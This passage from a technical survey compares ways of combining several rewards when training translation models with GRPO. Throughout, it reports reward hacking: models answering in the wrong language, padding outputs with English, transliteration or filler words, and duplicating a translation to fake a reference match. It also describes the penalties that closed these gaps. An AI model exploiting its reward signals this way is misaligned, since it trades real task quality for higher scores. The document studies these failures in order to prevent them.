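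$$\text{score} = 11.724 - 0.056\,L - 0.126\,c - 0.042\,n - 0.145\,v - 0.044\,p$$

where $L$ is the average number of words per sentence, and $c$, $n$, $v$ and $p$ are the percentages of words that are of Chinese origin, native Japanese, verbs and particles. A higher score means an easier text.

The formula subtracts five terms from a constant, and four of them are based on the percentages of certain kinds of Japanese word. English words presumably count as none of these, so adding them raises the score. A 20-word Japanese sentence with 30% words of Chinese origin, 50% native words, 10% verbs and 30% particles (the categories overlap) scores 1.95. Adding a 20-word English sentence leaves the average length unchanged and halves all four percentages, which raises the score to 6.28. The English sentence alone would score 10.6. For comparison, the Japanese for "Good morning! The weather is nice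 today" scores 6.44. The translation experiments report jReadability on a different scale, on which the highest values are about 1.

TRank is a neural network that reads a text and outputs a single number, higher for harder texts. Trokhymovych, Sen and Gerlach (2024), in *An Open Multilingual System for Scoring Readability of Wikipedia*, trained it on pairs of articles on the same subject, one from ordinary English Wikipedia and one from its simplified edition. For scores $S_1$ and $S_2$, the training loss is

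$$\max(0,\,-y(S_1 - S_2) + m)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the first text is the harder one and −1 if it is the easier one. The loss is zero once the harder text scores higher by at least the margin $m$. TRank then ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly in every one of 14 languages, most of which it had not seen in this training. Chinese was not among the 14, nor was any other East Asian language.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so TRank's zero point is arbitrary. TRank's unit depends on the margin and is unrelated to BLEURT's. Both texts in every training pair were English, so training did not teach the network to compare the difficulty of a Chinese text with that of an English one. *MO-GRPO* reversed the sign of the score so that easier text earned a higher reward, and made no other change to it.

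### Answering in English

Training Llama with summed GRPO on the Japanese task raised its average readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its BLEURT score from 0.65 to 0.60. GPT-4o-mini chose the trained model over the untrained one in 35.6% of cases, compared with 68.8% when the model was trained with MO-GRPO.

Llama learned during training to stop writing Japanese. A tenth of the way through, it still translated a test sentence beginning "Over the past decade, our lives have changed through technology" into Japanese, with a readability score of 0.33 and a BLEURT score of 0.69. By a third of the way through, it was paraphrasing the sentence in English, which scored 0.99 for readability and lowered BLEURT only to 0.57.

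The accuracy reward therefore also contributed to the problem. An answer in English is useless to someone who reads only Japanese, but it lowered the model's BLEURT score by just 0.12 and raised its readability score by 0.66.

The other two models mixed English into their Japanese. Qwen left the title of a painting untranslated and scored 1.0 on readability, against 0.86 for a version from MO-GRPO with a Japanese title. Sarashina translated a headline and added a long note in English, which described the translation as "suitable for elementary school children and easy to understand". In the clearest example from Ichihara and Jinnai, Sarashina produced the same Japanese sentence after two training methods, but after summed GRPO it added a garbled transliteration in Latin letters. The output with the transliteration scored higher on readability (1.0 against 0.74) and lower on BLEURT (0.72 against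 0.83).

Readability scores varied more than BLEURT scores throughout Llama's training, so they had more influence on the advantage. They also rose while the translations became less useful to Japanese readers. Readability's dominance made this over-optimisation worse because readability was also the easier reward to exploit.

A simplified group shows what MO-GRPO changes. Suppose seven of eight answers are Japanese translations with a BLEURT score of 0.69 and a readability score of 0.40, and the eighth is in English, with scores of 0.57 and 0.94. These are the scores of Llama's final outputs for the sentence above under the two methods. The totals are 1.09 and 1.51, so summed GRPO gives the English answer an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately, which gives the English answer −2.65 for BLEURT and +2.65 for readability. These cancel, as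 do the two values for each Japanese answer, so all eight advantages are zero.

In a real group the Japanese translations also differ from one another. MO-GRPO then discourages the English answer only if, measured in standard deviations, its BLEURT score is further below the group's average than its readability score is above average. The method doesn't detect whether an answer is in the wrong language. It works here because BLEURT penalises English slightly, and normalisation gives that small penalty more influence.

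The higher scores also did not guarantee a good translation. After MO-GRPO training, Llama did translate the sentence about technology into Japanese, but it rendered "working from home" with the Japanese word for school homework.

### A penalty for the wrong language

Before training, 14.7% of Llama's outputs on the Chinese task were not in Chinese, according to a language-detection program run on its outputs for 851 test sentences. GRPO can reinforce only outputs that the model already produces, and non-Chinese outputs were common. If they were spread evenly over the prompts, 72% of groups of eight outputs would contain at least one.

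Summed GRPO raised the share of non-Chinese outputs to 68.7%. Dr. GRPO, which has the same bias towards the more variable reward, raised it to 70.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. The judge rated Llama's translations worse after summed GRPO or Dr. GRPO than before training. Qwen improved under all three methods, most under MO-GRPO.

*MO-GRPO* then repeated the Llama runs with a repaired reward. It set TRank's score to 10, far above the usual range, whenever the detector classed an output as non-Chinese, so the output counted as extremely hard to read. The TRank averages in the results below include these penalties.

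| Method | Non-Chinese, no penalty | Non-Chinese, with penalty | BLEURT, with penalty | TRank, with penalty (lower is easier) | Win rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 14.7% | 14.7% | 0.69 | 1.39 | 50% |
| Summed GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 0.70 | −0.66 | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 1.2% | 0.70 | −0.64 | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% | 0.71 | −0.47 | 74.0% |

Adding the penalty reduced the number of non-Chinese outputs more than balancing the rewards did. Summed GRPO with the penalty produced about 10 such outputs, MO-GRPO without it produced about 48, and MO-GRPO with it produced about 5.

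The penalty works under summed GRPO because, in a group where one answer is in the wrong language, it outweighs every other difference and gives that answer a strongly negative advantage. Once all the answers are in Chinese, the penalty no longer varies and has no effect. Its exact size hardly matters under MO-GRPO, where setting the score to 100 instead of 10 would give almost the same advantages.

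With the penalty in place, MO-GRPO's win rate was 2.5 points higher than summed GRPO's. That gap is too small to show which method is better. In Ichihara and Jinnai's Japanese experiment, which used the same judge, win rates had a standard deviation of 1.8 to 1.9 points across three training runs that differed only in random seed. *MO-GRPO* concludes from this test that the two methods perform comparably when the rewards are well designed.

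Much of the improvement in TRank came from removing the penalised outputs. Without them, the averages would be roughly −0.1 for the untrained model, −0.8 for summed GRPO and −0.5 for MO-GRPO, so summed GRPO still lowered the readability score more than MO-GRPO did. It is uncertain whether its Chinese was any easier to read, because TRank's developers did not test the metric on Chinese.

A penalty like this only stops failures that the developer has already noticed and can detect automatically. A language detector would probably accept both Qwen's Japanese sentence with an English title in it and Sarashina's correct translation followed by Latin letters.

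### Two, four or six answers per prompt

The main runs used groups of eight answers per prompt. *MO-GRPO* also trained Sarashina on the Japanese task with smaller groups. Before training, the model scored 0.66 on BLEURT and 0.70 on readability.

| Answers per prompt | Summed GRPO: BLEURT | Summed GRPO: readability | MO-GRPO: BLEURT | MO-GRPO: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
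| 4 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

With two answers per prompt, summed GRPO improved both scores. BLEURT fell only with larger groups, likely because they contain more answers with extreme readability scores and give a less noisy estimate of how to raise the total reward, so the same number of training steps moves the model further in the wrong direction. The drop from 0.67 to 0.64 is unlikely to be chance, since BLEURT varied by only about 0.005 between Ichihara and Jinnai's runs of summed GRPO on this task.

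MO-GRPO's results hardly changed with group size, even though with groups of two it learns only from pairs in which one translation is both more accurate and more readable. When the two rewards disagree about a pair, they cancel out exactly. Summed GRPO also learns from those pairs, and it favours the translation with the larger lead in reward, which is usually the more readable one.

These Sarashina runs are the best evidence for MO-GRPO. Training on BLEURT alone brought the model to 0.70, so MO-GRPO achieved nearly all of that gain while also improving readability. Summed GRPO reached a higher total, 1.51 with six answers per prompt against 1.45 for MO-GRPO, but that total put too little weight on accuracy.

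The two rewards conflicted during MO-GRPO training on Japanese. Their correlation was negative but well above −1, and it weakened as training went on. It may have weakened because answers padded with English, which score high on readability and low on BLEURT, became rarer.

Summed GRPO and MO-GRPO performed similarly on the language pairs where summed GRPO caused no damage. In translation from German into English, both scored 0.76 on BLEURT and 0.72 on readability. From Russian into English, both scored 0.78 on BLEURT, and MO-GRPO scored slightly higher on readability (0.70 against 0.68). The readability figures are hard to interpret because the paper labels them jReadability although the output was English.

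### An 88.8% win rate with unchanged rewards

Qwen's result on the Japanese task doesn't fit the others. Training with MO-GRPO changed neither BLEURT nor readability, yet GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 88.8% of cases. The figure was lower, at 74.0%, for Llama on the Chinese task with the penalty, where both rewards improved. *MO-GRPO* suggests that Qwen gained little because it isn't specialised for Japanese. This may explain why the rewards didn't change, but not why GPT-4o-mini so often preferred the trained model.

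This may be partly because a win rate counts how often one translation is better, not by how much. A tiny improvement in nearly every sentence would produce a very high win rate but could disappear when the average rewards are rounded to two decimal places.

The training may also have fixed problems that affected the judge's assessment but had little effect on the rewards, such as stray comments or foreign words in Qwen's original output. Adding foreign words raises jReadability, so removing them lowers it. If the remaining Japanese also became simpler, the two effects could cancel out. In that case, the translations improved in a way that the rewards were too crude to measure.

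The judge may also have been wrong. Language models used as judges can favour an answer for its position or style, and telling GPT-4o-mini to ignore the order of the two answers doesn't guarantee that it did. The win rates also can't be compared directly between models, because each model was judged against its own untrained version, and a weaker version is easier to beat.

Human raters could decide between these explanations, but the experiments used none, which *MO-GRPO* lists among its limitations. The large differences in the Llama runs are still convincing because they don't depend on the judge's preferences. An answer in the wrong language is easy to recognise, and the language detector confirmed the problem for Chinese. The evidence for the smaller differences in translation quality is much weaker.

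### Setting the scale by hand

A larger weight on BLEURT in the sum might have prevented the failure without any normalisation. As a rough check, the table compares the flawed output from summed GRPO in each published example with a better translation of the same input from another method. The last column gives the BLEURT weight above which the better translation has the higher total, with the readability weight fixed at 1.

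| Model and flaw | Flawed output: BLEURT, readability | Better output: BLEURT, readability | BLEURT weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, answer entirely in English | 0.57, 0.94 | 0.69, 0.40 | 4.5 |
| Sarashina, transliteration added | 0.72, 1.00 | 0.83, 0.74 | 2.4 |
| Qwen, title left in English | 0.68, 1.00 | 0.77, 0.86 | 1.6 |
| Sarashina, English note added | 0.61, 0.77 | 0.77, 0.57 | 1.3 |

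A weight of 5 would have been enough in all four cases, and a developer could plausibly have found it after one or two failed runs. But the researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so they may not be typical. The weight needed also varies more than threefold between them.

Ichihara and Jinnai's method, AW-GRPO, adjusts the weights automatically. It keeps the plain sum but measures how fast each reward has risen over recent steps. It multiplies the weight of reward $k$ by $\exp(-\eta s_k)$, where $s_k$ is the slope of that reward and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. A reward that rises quickly therefore loses weight, and one that falls gains it. The method then limits each weight to a fixed range and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

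Over three runs with Sarashina, AW-GRPO's weights averaged 0.69 for BLEURT and 0.31 for readability, a ratio of 2.2 to 1. BLEURT stayed at the untrained model's 0.66, while readability rose from 0.70 to 0.80. In the same study, summed GRPO ended with a BLEURT of 0.63 and a readability of 0.86, and the judge preferred AW-GRPO's translations in 74.5% of cases. A modest change in the weights was therefore enough to stop the loss of accuracy, although the weights moved during training, and a fixed ratio of 2.2 might not have worked as well. MO-GRPO's translations with the same model were more accurate than AW-GRPO's but less readable, with scores of about 0.69 for BLEURT and 0.75 for readability. One weakness of AW-GRPO is that it reduces the weight of any reward that rises quickly, even if the improvement is real.

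The fixed-scale run in *MO-GRPO*, which did only slightly worse than normalising within each group, is closer to a hand-set scale. It used means and standard deviations from the 2021 WMT data. These worked well enough on the 2024 test set, although the paper warns that a fixed scale can make learning unstable.

A sensible fixed scale would probably have been enough for these two tasks. MO-GRPO's practical advantage is that it finds a workable scale without a separate measurement or a series of trial runs. Finding weights by hand gets harder with more rewards, but the translation experiments never used more than two.

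*MO-GRPO* lists weighting all rewards equally as a limitation when some goals matter more than others or some reward models are less reliable. In these experiments, jReadability was the less reliable reward, and normalisation reduced its influence only because its scores also varied more than BLEURT's.

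## Translation models trained on several quality measures

The models trained for readable Japanese and Chinese had two goals, with one reward for each. Developers of general translation models often use several rewards for a single goal, translation quality, because a model can learn to score higher on any one automatic measure without translating better.

### Better scores, worse names

*Incentivizing Parametric Knowledge via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Cross-Cultural Entity Translation* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Comet as its measure of quality. On general text, the model's score on the related metric xCOMET rose from 74.46 to 78.32. Another test, XC-Translate, has almost 50,000 sentences containing names of books, films, places and other things that have an established form in each language. On this test, the share of translations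 with an accepted form of the name fell from 20.19% to 18.94%. With so many sentences, the drop is too large to come from the choice of sentences, though another training run might have given a different figure.

Zhou and colleagues call this the "fluency trap". The label is slightly misleading, since Comet tends to favour adequacy over fluency when the two conflict. Their explanation is more convincing than the label. Comet gives a whole sentence one score, which a wrong name barely changes. The rise in xCOMET may also overstate the improvement, because xCOMET belongs to the same family of metrics and probably shares some of Comet's biases.

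Their own reward checks the name directly:

$$R = g_{\text{format}} \cdot g_{\text{length}} \cdot (0.2 + m)$$

$m$ is 1 if the translation contains any form of the name listed in Wikidata, and 0 otherwise. The factor $g_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required structure, and $g_{\text{length}}$ is 1 if the translation is at most twice as long as the average reference. If either check fails, the reward is zero. Without these checks, outputs became extremely long and the model got the reward by listing many possible names.

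Training on this reward raised name accuracy to 29.25%. The untrained model already produced many of the right names among 128 attempts, so GRPO had correct answers to reinforce. But xCOMET rose only to 75.71, much less than with Comet as the reward. Each reward led to a higher score than the other on the test closest to it. The comparison swaps one reward for the other, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on both would keep both gains.

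### Gaps in quality estimation

Quality estimation doesn't need a human translation, so it is attractive for languages with little translated text. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used MetricX in this mode to train LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a model for about 100 languages. With MetricX as the only reward, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. MetricX scores an output against the source sentence whatever language the output is in, so even an exact copy of the source can get a perfect score. It also did not penalise some additions and omissions.

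MetricX can also take a human reference, which the user appends to the translation. A model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to exploit this by writing its translation twice, so that the second copy took the place of a matching reference. It did this in every output, but the 8-billion-parameter models never did.

The repaired reward, which Liu, Ouyang and colleagues call WALAR, adds two checks:

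$$r = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the output is in the wrong language} \\ \text{MetricX} + 20\,F_1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

MetricX runs from −25 to 0 here, where 0 is best. $F_1$ measures how well the words of the source and the translation match, using an embedding model that places words with similar meanings close together. It is the harmonic mean of the share of translated words that match a word in the source and the share of source words that match a word in the translation. Added material lowers the first share, and omissions lower the second.

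The table shows what each part contributed. The quality scores are averages for translation from the main test languages. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that works across many languages. In the xCOMET column, outputs in the wrong language receive the minimum score.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens (reference: 62) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
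| MetricX | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| WALAR | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The language check fixed the most damaging failure, but spBLEU remained below the original model's. Adding word matching raised spBLEU above that level and brought the length close to the reference. *Mending the Holes* describes WALAR as best on both quality metrics, but its xCOMET is slightly lower than that of the version without word matching. A developer who looked only at xCOMET would have dropped word matching, the part of the reward that prevents padding.

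The word-matching reward encourages translations that mix two languages, because a source word copied into the translation matches itself perfectly. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues therefore remove foreign segments from the output before they calculate $F_1$.

Its weight matters too. The next table gives results on validation data, where a weight of 0 leaves MetricX and the language check.

| Weight on word matching | spBLEU | xCOMET |
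|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | 73.99 |
| 10 | 19.21 | 73.44 |
| 15 | 19.55 | 72.85 |
| 20 | 19.71 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | 71.09 |

A weight of 5 gave four-fifths of the improvement in spBLEU and the best xCOMET. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues chose 20 because they trusted spBLEU more than neural metrics, which their training optimises directly. Both scores were worse at 25 than at 20, so even a small increase in the weight of a helpful reward can do harm. Normalising each reward separately would have removed the need to convert a score between 0 and 1 to MetricX's 25-point scale, but they would still have had to decide how much word matching should count.

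WALAR uses ordinary GRPO with summed rewards, and human raters confirmed its improvement. They preferred its translations to the original model's in 42% of cases from Azerbaijani to Portuguese (against about 24% for the original) and 51% from English to Kannada (against about 10%). The gain came from finding and closing particular gaps, without changing how GRPO combines rewards.

### BLEU as a check on Comet

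Where human translations are available, BLEU can serve as a second measure that takes little compute. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that training only on Comet or its quality-estimation version, CometKiwi, kept the reward high while BLEU fell rapidly. They attribute the fall to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. BLEU and Comet rose together when they trained on the sum of the two with equal weights, replacing the sum with −2 if the output had the wrong format.

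That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because both curves now show training rewards. The main evaluation has the same problem, because it averages BLEU, Comet and CometKiwi. Two of these are rewards, and the third is closely related to one of them. On texts from the training domains, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.27 on this average and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 66.05. That lead doesn't show that the 7-billion-parameter model translates better, because it is small and only that model was trained to raise these measures.

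It is also debatable whether a fall in BLEU means that translations got worse. BLEU penalises a correct translation that uses different words from the reference. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, designed a reward for translation between Tibetan and Chinese around this objection. An embedding model turns the output and the reference into vectors, and $s$ is the cosine similarity between them. The reward is

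$$R = 1.5 \cdot \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right) + 1.0 \cdot L$$

where $\tau$ is a minimum similarity that the model already reaches before reinforcement learning, and $L$ is 1 if the output uses a single script and 0 if it mixes languages. Two paraphrases with the same meaning should earn about the same reward.

They used the same approach for Tibetan headlines. The resulting model's headlines shared fewer word sequences with the references than those of a model trained by imitation, but had a win rate 16.1 points higher when language models judged them. Better text can therefore have lower overlap with the references. Adding BLEU to this reward would pull the model back towards the references' wording, so an extra measure isn't always a safeguard. The falling BLEU was a useful warning for Ye and colleagues because the outputs also contained copied source words. Without such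 signs, it could have meant only that the model was expressing the same meaning in different words.

Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, a mixed-language output can still get a higher reward than a clean one if its rescaled similarity is higher by more than 0.67, so the language check is not the hard constraint they describe. WALAR's rule is stricter because it gives a wrong-language output −25 regardless of its other scores.

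### Normalised scores with fixed penalties

CAT-Translate, a family of models for Japanese and English from the company CyberAgent, uses MO-GRPO in the last stage of training. Jinnai (2026), in *CAT-Translate*, who also worked on the original method, built versions with 0.8, 1.4, 3.3 and 7 billion parameters. After training on example translations, the models wrote fluently but made small, noticeable mistakes that could cost them users' trust. The reward for the final stage is

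$$R = \text{norm}(\text{MetricX}) + 0.1\,\text{norm}(\text{BLEU}) - \lambda_1\,\text{FmtDist} - \lambda_2\,\text{Length}$$

MetricX is the main measure because its scores agree well with human ratings and it runs on modest hardware. Jinnai lists three gaps: MetricX does not check the output's language, ignores most formatting, and does not penalise explanations added to a translation. BLEU is a second signal that is harder to exploit and rewards exact technical terms.

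The format penalty depends on the number of edits needed to turn the source's sequence of formatting characters, such as line breaks and asterisks, into the translation's. Up to five edits bring no penalty, and more than 15 set the whole reward to zero. There is no length penalty if the translation is between 0.8 and 1.2 times the length of the reference, and the reward is zero if it is less than half or more than twice as long as the reference. Between these limits, both penalties grow linearly.

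Jinnai normalises only MetricX and BLEU, and keeps the penalties absolute because the rules are easy to learn and the model should follow them however good the translation is. Normalising a penalty would also make a trivial difference in formatting count as much as a serious one whenever it was the only difference in the group. The reward has no separate language check, so BLEU and the length limit have to catch a copied source sentence.

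BLEU's weight of 0.1 gives it far less influence than MetricX. If the two scores were uncorrelated, BLEU would account for about 1% of the variance in their weighted sum. BLEU changes which of two translations ranks higher only when the difference in their BLEU scores, measured in standard deviations, is more than ten times the opposing difference in MetricX. CAT-Translate therefore uses normalisation to make the weights independent of the scores' units, and deliberately sets those weights so that MetricX dominates.

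Ye and colleagues add the same kind of measure, BLEU, to a neural metric, Comet, but probably end up with the opposite emphasis. Translations of one sentence tend to differ more in BLEU than in Comet, because changing one word breaks several matching word sequences. BLEU therefore has more influence on a plain sum than its equal weight suggests.

In the CAT-Translate formula, Jinnai sets $R$ to zero whenever it would be negative. Normalised scores average zero, so roughly half of the acceptable translations in a group would have a negative sum. As written, the formula gives them the same reward as an output that breaks the format or length limits. The implementation may shift the scores first, but the formula doesn't include this step.

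The reward rose during training. Jinnai published curves only for the 1.4-billion-parameter model because hardware faults interrupted the other runs, but he reports similar trends for those. He also read outputs during training and noticed no exploitation of the reward. This check matters more than the curves, because the reward would rise whether or not the model was exploiting it.

The final evaluation used business conversations, court proceedings, and medical, financial and patent texts. The held-out measure was M-Prometheus, a language model that rates translations from 1 to 5.

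| Model | BLEU | M-Prometheus |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-Translate 7B | 37.7 | 4.08 |
| CAT-Translate 3.3B | 36.2 | 3.73 |
| CAT-Translate 1.4B | 33.7 | 4.03 |
| CAT-Translate 0.8B | 30.4 | 3.66 |
| TranslateGemma 12B (Google) | 32.2 | 4.26 |
| Shisa v2.1 3B (general-purpose) | 14.3 | 4.59 |
| HY-MT1.5 7B (Tencent) | 10.6 | 2.07 |

CAT-Translate leads on BLEU, one of its training rewards, but five other models score higher than its largest version on M-Prometheus. This could be a sign of over-optimisation, but M-Prometheus scores are not reliable enough to confirm or rule this out. In a published medical example, Shisa's answer adds a long note about its word choices, which BLEU would penalise. It also names the wrong drug, dexamethasone instead of fludrocortisone. M-Prometheus gave it 5 out of 5, the same score as CAT-Translate's correct translation. Jinnai criticises the note but not the drug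 error. Wrong names are easy to miss in fluent sentences, and Comet also missed one.

### Five measures at once

TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5 are multilingual models, and each has five measures in its reward. In *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google's Translate Research Team lists MetricX and four others:

- AutoMQM, a language model that marks individual errors and their severity
- chrF, which counts character sequences shared with a reference
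- a "naturalness" judge, which marks phrases that a native speaker wouldn't use
- a general reward model for reasoning, following instructions and other skills

AutoMQM and the naturalness judge score particular words, but standard GRPO would spread the penalty for one wrong word over the whole sentence. Google's algorithm instead calculates an advantage for each token from these two measures and adds it to the advantage from the sentence-level scores. It then normalises the combined advantages over the batch.

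As in GDPO, this batch step doesn't change the measures' relative influence. The team set that influence mainly by hand, doubling chrF and rescaling MetricX to bring them roughly into line with the other rewards. This resembles the fixed scale that did nearly as well as normalisation within each group in the original MO-GRPO experiments. The report doesn't compare different mixtures, so it is unknown whether this approach balanced the five measures.

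It does contain a human evaluation, which is more informative. Professional translators marked errors in ten language pairs using the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme. The last column averages their scores over these pairs, while the automatic scores cover 55 pairs.

| Model | MetricX (lower is better) | Comet 22 (higher is better) | Human MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, before translation training | 4.04 | 83.1 | 6.43 |
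| TranslateGemma 27B | 3.09 | 84.4 | 5.85 |
| TranslateGemma 12B | 3.60 | 83.5 | 7.94 |

The human ratings confirm that the 27-billion-parameter model improved overall. They improved for seven language pairs and were practically unchanged for the two with German as the target. For English to German, the MetricX score did improve, falling from 1.63 to 1.19, but on a different test set. For Japanese to English, the human score got worse, going from 11.6 to 13.4. The translators found more mistranslated names but fewer errors of other kinds, as Zhou and colleagues had found with Comet. This happened even though the model was trained with five rewards, one of which can mark a single wrong word. The example translations used earlier in training could also be responsible.

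The results for the smaller TranslateGemma give a clearer reason to be cautious about automatic scores. It scores better than the original 27-billion-parameter Gemma on both MetricX and Comet 22, but human raters judged it worse in seven of the ten pairs. Comet 22 was not used as a reward, so it is a held-out measure in the usual sense. Differences in test sets and languages may explain part of the disagreement, but Comet 22 may also miss some of the same errors as MetricX.

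HY-MT1.5 comes closest to treating adequacy and fluency as separate goals. In *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025), Tencent's Hunyuan team describes a language model that scores each translation for accuracy, fluency, consistency, cultural appropriateness and readability. A weighted combination of these scores is the GRPO reward, but the team doesn't publish the weighting.

Because the scores are combined first, the dimension that varies most can still dominate, whatever the scoring instructions were meant to do. Fluency and readability probably also overlap, since the same model judges both, so together they may count for more than either weight implies.

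The best available comparison is with the team's previous 7-billion-parameter model, which used a single overall score. On five groups of language pairs, xCOMET rose by 0.003 to 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, and CometKiwi by 0.001 to 0.029. Most of these gains are small, and the report doesn't establish that only the reward changed. Human raters gave the 1.8-billion-parameter version 2.74 out of 4 for Chinese and English, ahead of Microsoft's translator at 2.69. Their score combines accuracy, fluency and idiomatic language, so it can't show whether one improved at the expense of another.

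High scores on standard tests didn't carry over to every kind of text. HY-MT1.5 7B scored well above CAT-Translate 7B with M-Prometheus on the WMT sets that Jinnai used for validation (3.67 against 3.14), but CAT-Translate 7B scored higher on his professional texts. In one medical example, HY-MT1.5 repeated the same sentence until it reached the output limit.

### Separating the rewards from the rest of the training

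A finished model can show that a mixture of rewards is usable, and human ratings can show that the model is good, but neither shows that the rule for combining the rewards made it good. CAT-Translate's published comparisons are against models with different training data, sizes and starting models, and include no version trained on a plain sum of the rewards. TranslateGemma's human ratings compare the model before and after two stages of training, so they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, let alone the choice of rewards. WALAR's experiments are more informative about individual rewards because they add one part at a time to the same model.

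Normalisation also can't help when all the measures miss the same fault. Suppose a flawed translation $a$ scores higher than a good translation $b$ on every reward. The difference between their advantages is

$$A_a - A_b = \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k\,(r_{a,k} - r_{b,k})$$

where $c_k$ is $w_k/\sigma$ for summed GRPO and $w_k/\sigma_k$ for per-reward normalisation. These factors are positive, and so is every difference in brackets. The flawed translation therefore gets the larger advantage under both methods, and no choice of positive weights can reverse the order.

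In an example from Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, the prompt asked for Chinese but the output was in Korean. The output still scored 97.9 out of 100 on xCOMET and −2.36 on MetricX, where the worst possible score is −25. Averaging the two metrics would also give it an excellent score. Only adding a measure with a different weakness, such as a language detector, would change the result.

None of these projects gives adequacy and fluency their own rewards and normalises the two separately, so the most direct test of balancing them is still missing. HY-MT1.5 scores both but combines the scores before normalising, TranslateGemma has a naturalness reward but scales its measures by hand, and CAT-Translate normalises two measures of overall quality. The original MO-GRPO experiments paired accuracy with readability, which is a different goal from fluency. A proper test would involve training the same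 model on the same data with and without separate normalisation. Bilingual raters would then judge meaning, while other readers would judge the translation without seeing the source.

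## Live speech translation: quality against delay

In live speech translation, the same model has been trained with several ways of combining two rewards, a controlled comparison that is missing from text translation. The second reward is speed rather than fluency.

A live translation system translates while the speaker is still talking. It receives the speech in short chunks, and after each one it either writes more of the translation or waits. It can't change what it has already written. Waiting adds delay but often improves quality, because later words can clarify earlier ones. *SeqPO-SiMT* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that hears "bark" and may have to wait for "tree" to translate it correctly.

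### Measuring delay

The standard measures of delay compare the system with an ideal interpreter who starts when the speaker starts and spaces the words evenly over the sentence. Suppose a sentence lasts 6 seconds and the reference translation has six words, so the ideal times are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds. A system that writes two words after every 2 seconds of speech is 2 seconds late with the first word, 1 second late with the second, and continues to alternate between the two. Averaging these delays up to and including the first word written once the sentence has ended, here the fifth, gives 1.6 seconds.

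The older measure, average lagging, uses the length of the reference to space the ideal words. If the system adds three meaningless words to each of its first two outputs, it runs ahead of the ideal interpreter and its measured delay falls below zero. Papi, Gaido and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in real output. In *Over-Generation Cannot Be Rewarded*, they proposed length-adaptive average lagging (LAAL), which uses the length of the translation or the reference, whichever is longer. For one Spanish translation with a true delay of 846 milliseconds, average lagging gave 198 and LAAL gave 707.

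StreamLAAL applies LAAL to long recordings. A program first divides the output into pieces that match the $S$ reference sentences, and the measure then averages over them:

$$\text{StreamLAAL} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{1}{\tau_s}\sum_{i=1}^{\tau_s}\left(d_i - (i-1)\,\frac{T_s}{\max(n_s,\,n_s^{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the amount of speech the system had received, counted from the start of the sentence, when it wrote word $i$, and $T_s$ is the sentence's duration. The translation has $n_s$ words, the reference has $n_s^{\text{ref}}$, and $\tau_s$ is the position of the first word written once the sentence has ended. The measured delay excludes computing time.

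LAAL reduces the benefit of padding but doesn't remove it. In the six-second example, the padded output still gets a delay of 0.8 seconds instead of 1.6. StreamLAAL also depends on how well the segmentation program divides the output. *Better Late Than Never* (Polák, Papi and colleagues, 2025) compared StreamLAAL with the actual time between a spoken word and its translation. With the original program, it put only 82% of system pairs in the right order, and reached 90% only when the two systems' delays differed by about a second. With a better program, the same calculation ordered 94% of pairs correctly.

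### Per-reward normalisation and meaningless output

Xu and colleagues used GRPO to train a model for live text translation between Chinese and English. They normalised the quality score (Comet) and the delay measure (average lagging) separately within groups of five translations, and gave quality twice the weight. Without normalisation, quality was lower at the same delay, so normalising helped to balance the two goals.

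When Xu and colleagues used normalisation alone, the model still exploited the latency reward by writing many meaningless words. The delay fell sharply and even became negative, while Comet kept dropping. Doubling the weight on quality wasn't enough, because a translation with filler still gains whenever its advantage in speed is more than twice its loss in quality, both measured in standard deviations. Filler is also much easier to learn than better translation. Average lagging made the problem worse because it rewards filler heavily.

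Xu and colleagues solved this by setting a limit below which a shorter delay earned nothing more. With the limit, the delay fell quickly at first and then rose slightly, while Comet improved and then levelled off. The limit equals the number of source words in a chunk, and the published formula applies it after normalising the delay. That can't be right for chunks of more than two words. No delay in a group of five can be more than two standard deviations above the mean, so every normalised delay would fall below the limit and the latency reward would be constant. The limit presumably applies to the delay before normalising.

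### Hierarchical Policy Optimization

With a limit on the latency reward, the model is still rewarded for translating quickly and badly, as long as the delay stays above the limit. In *Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech*, Ouyang, Ding and colleagues (2026) instead make the latency reward conditional on quality. Developers also use conditional rewards in mathematical reasoning.

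The method, HPO for short, starts from a 4-billion-parameter model that has already learned from artificial examples of live translation. An alignment program produced these examples by matching words in the transcript to words in the translation. It ignored how much later context a translator would need, so the examples sometimes teach the model to translate too early. HPO then continues training as follows:

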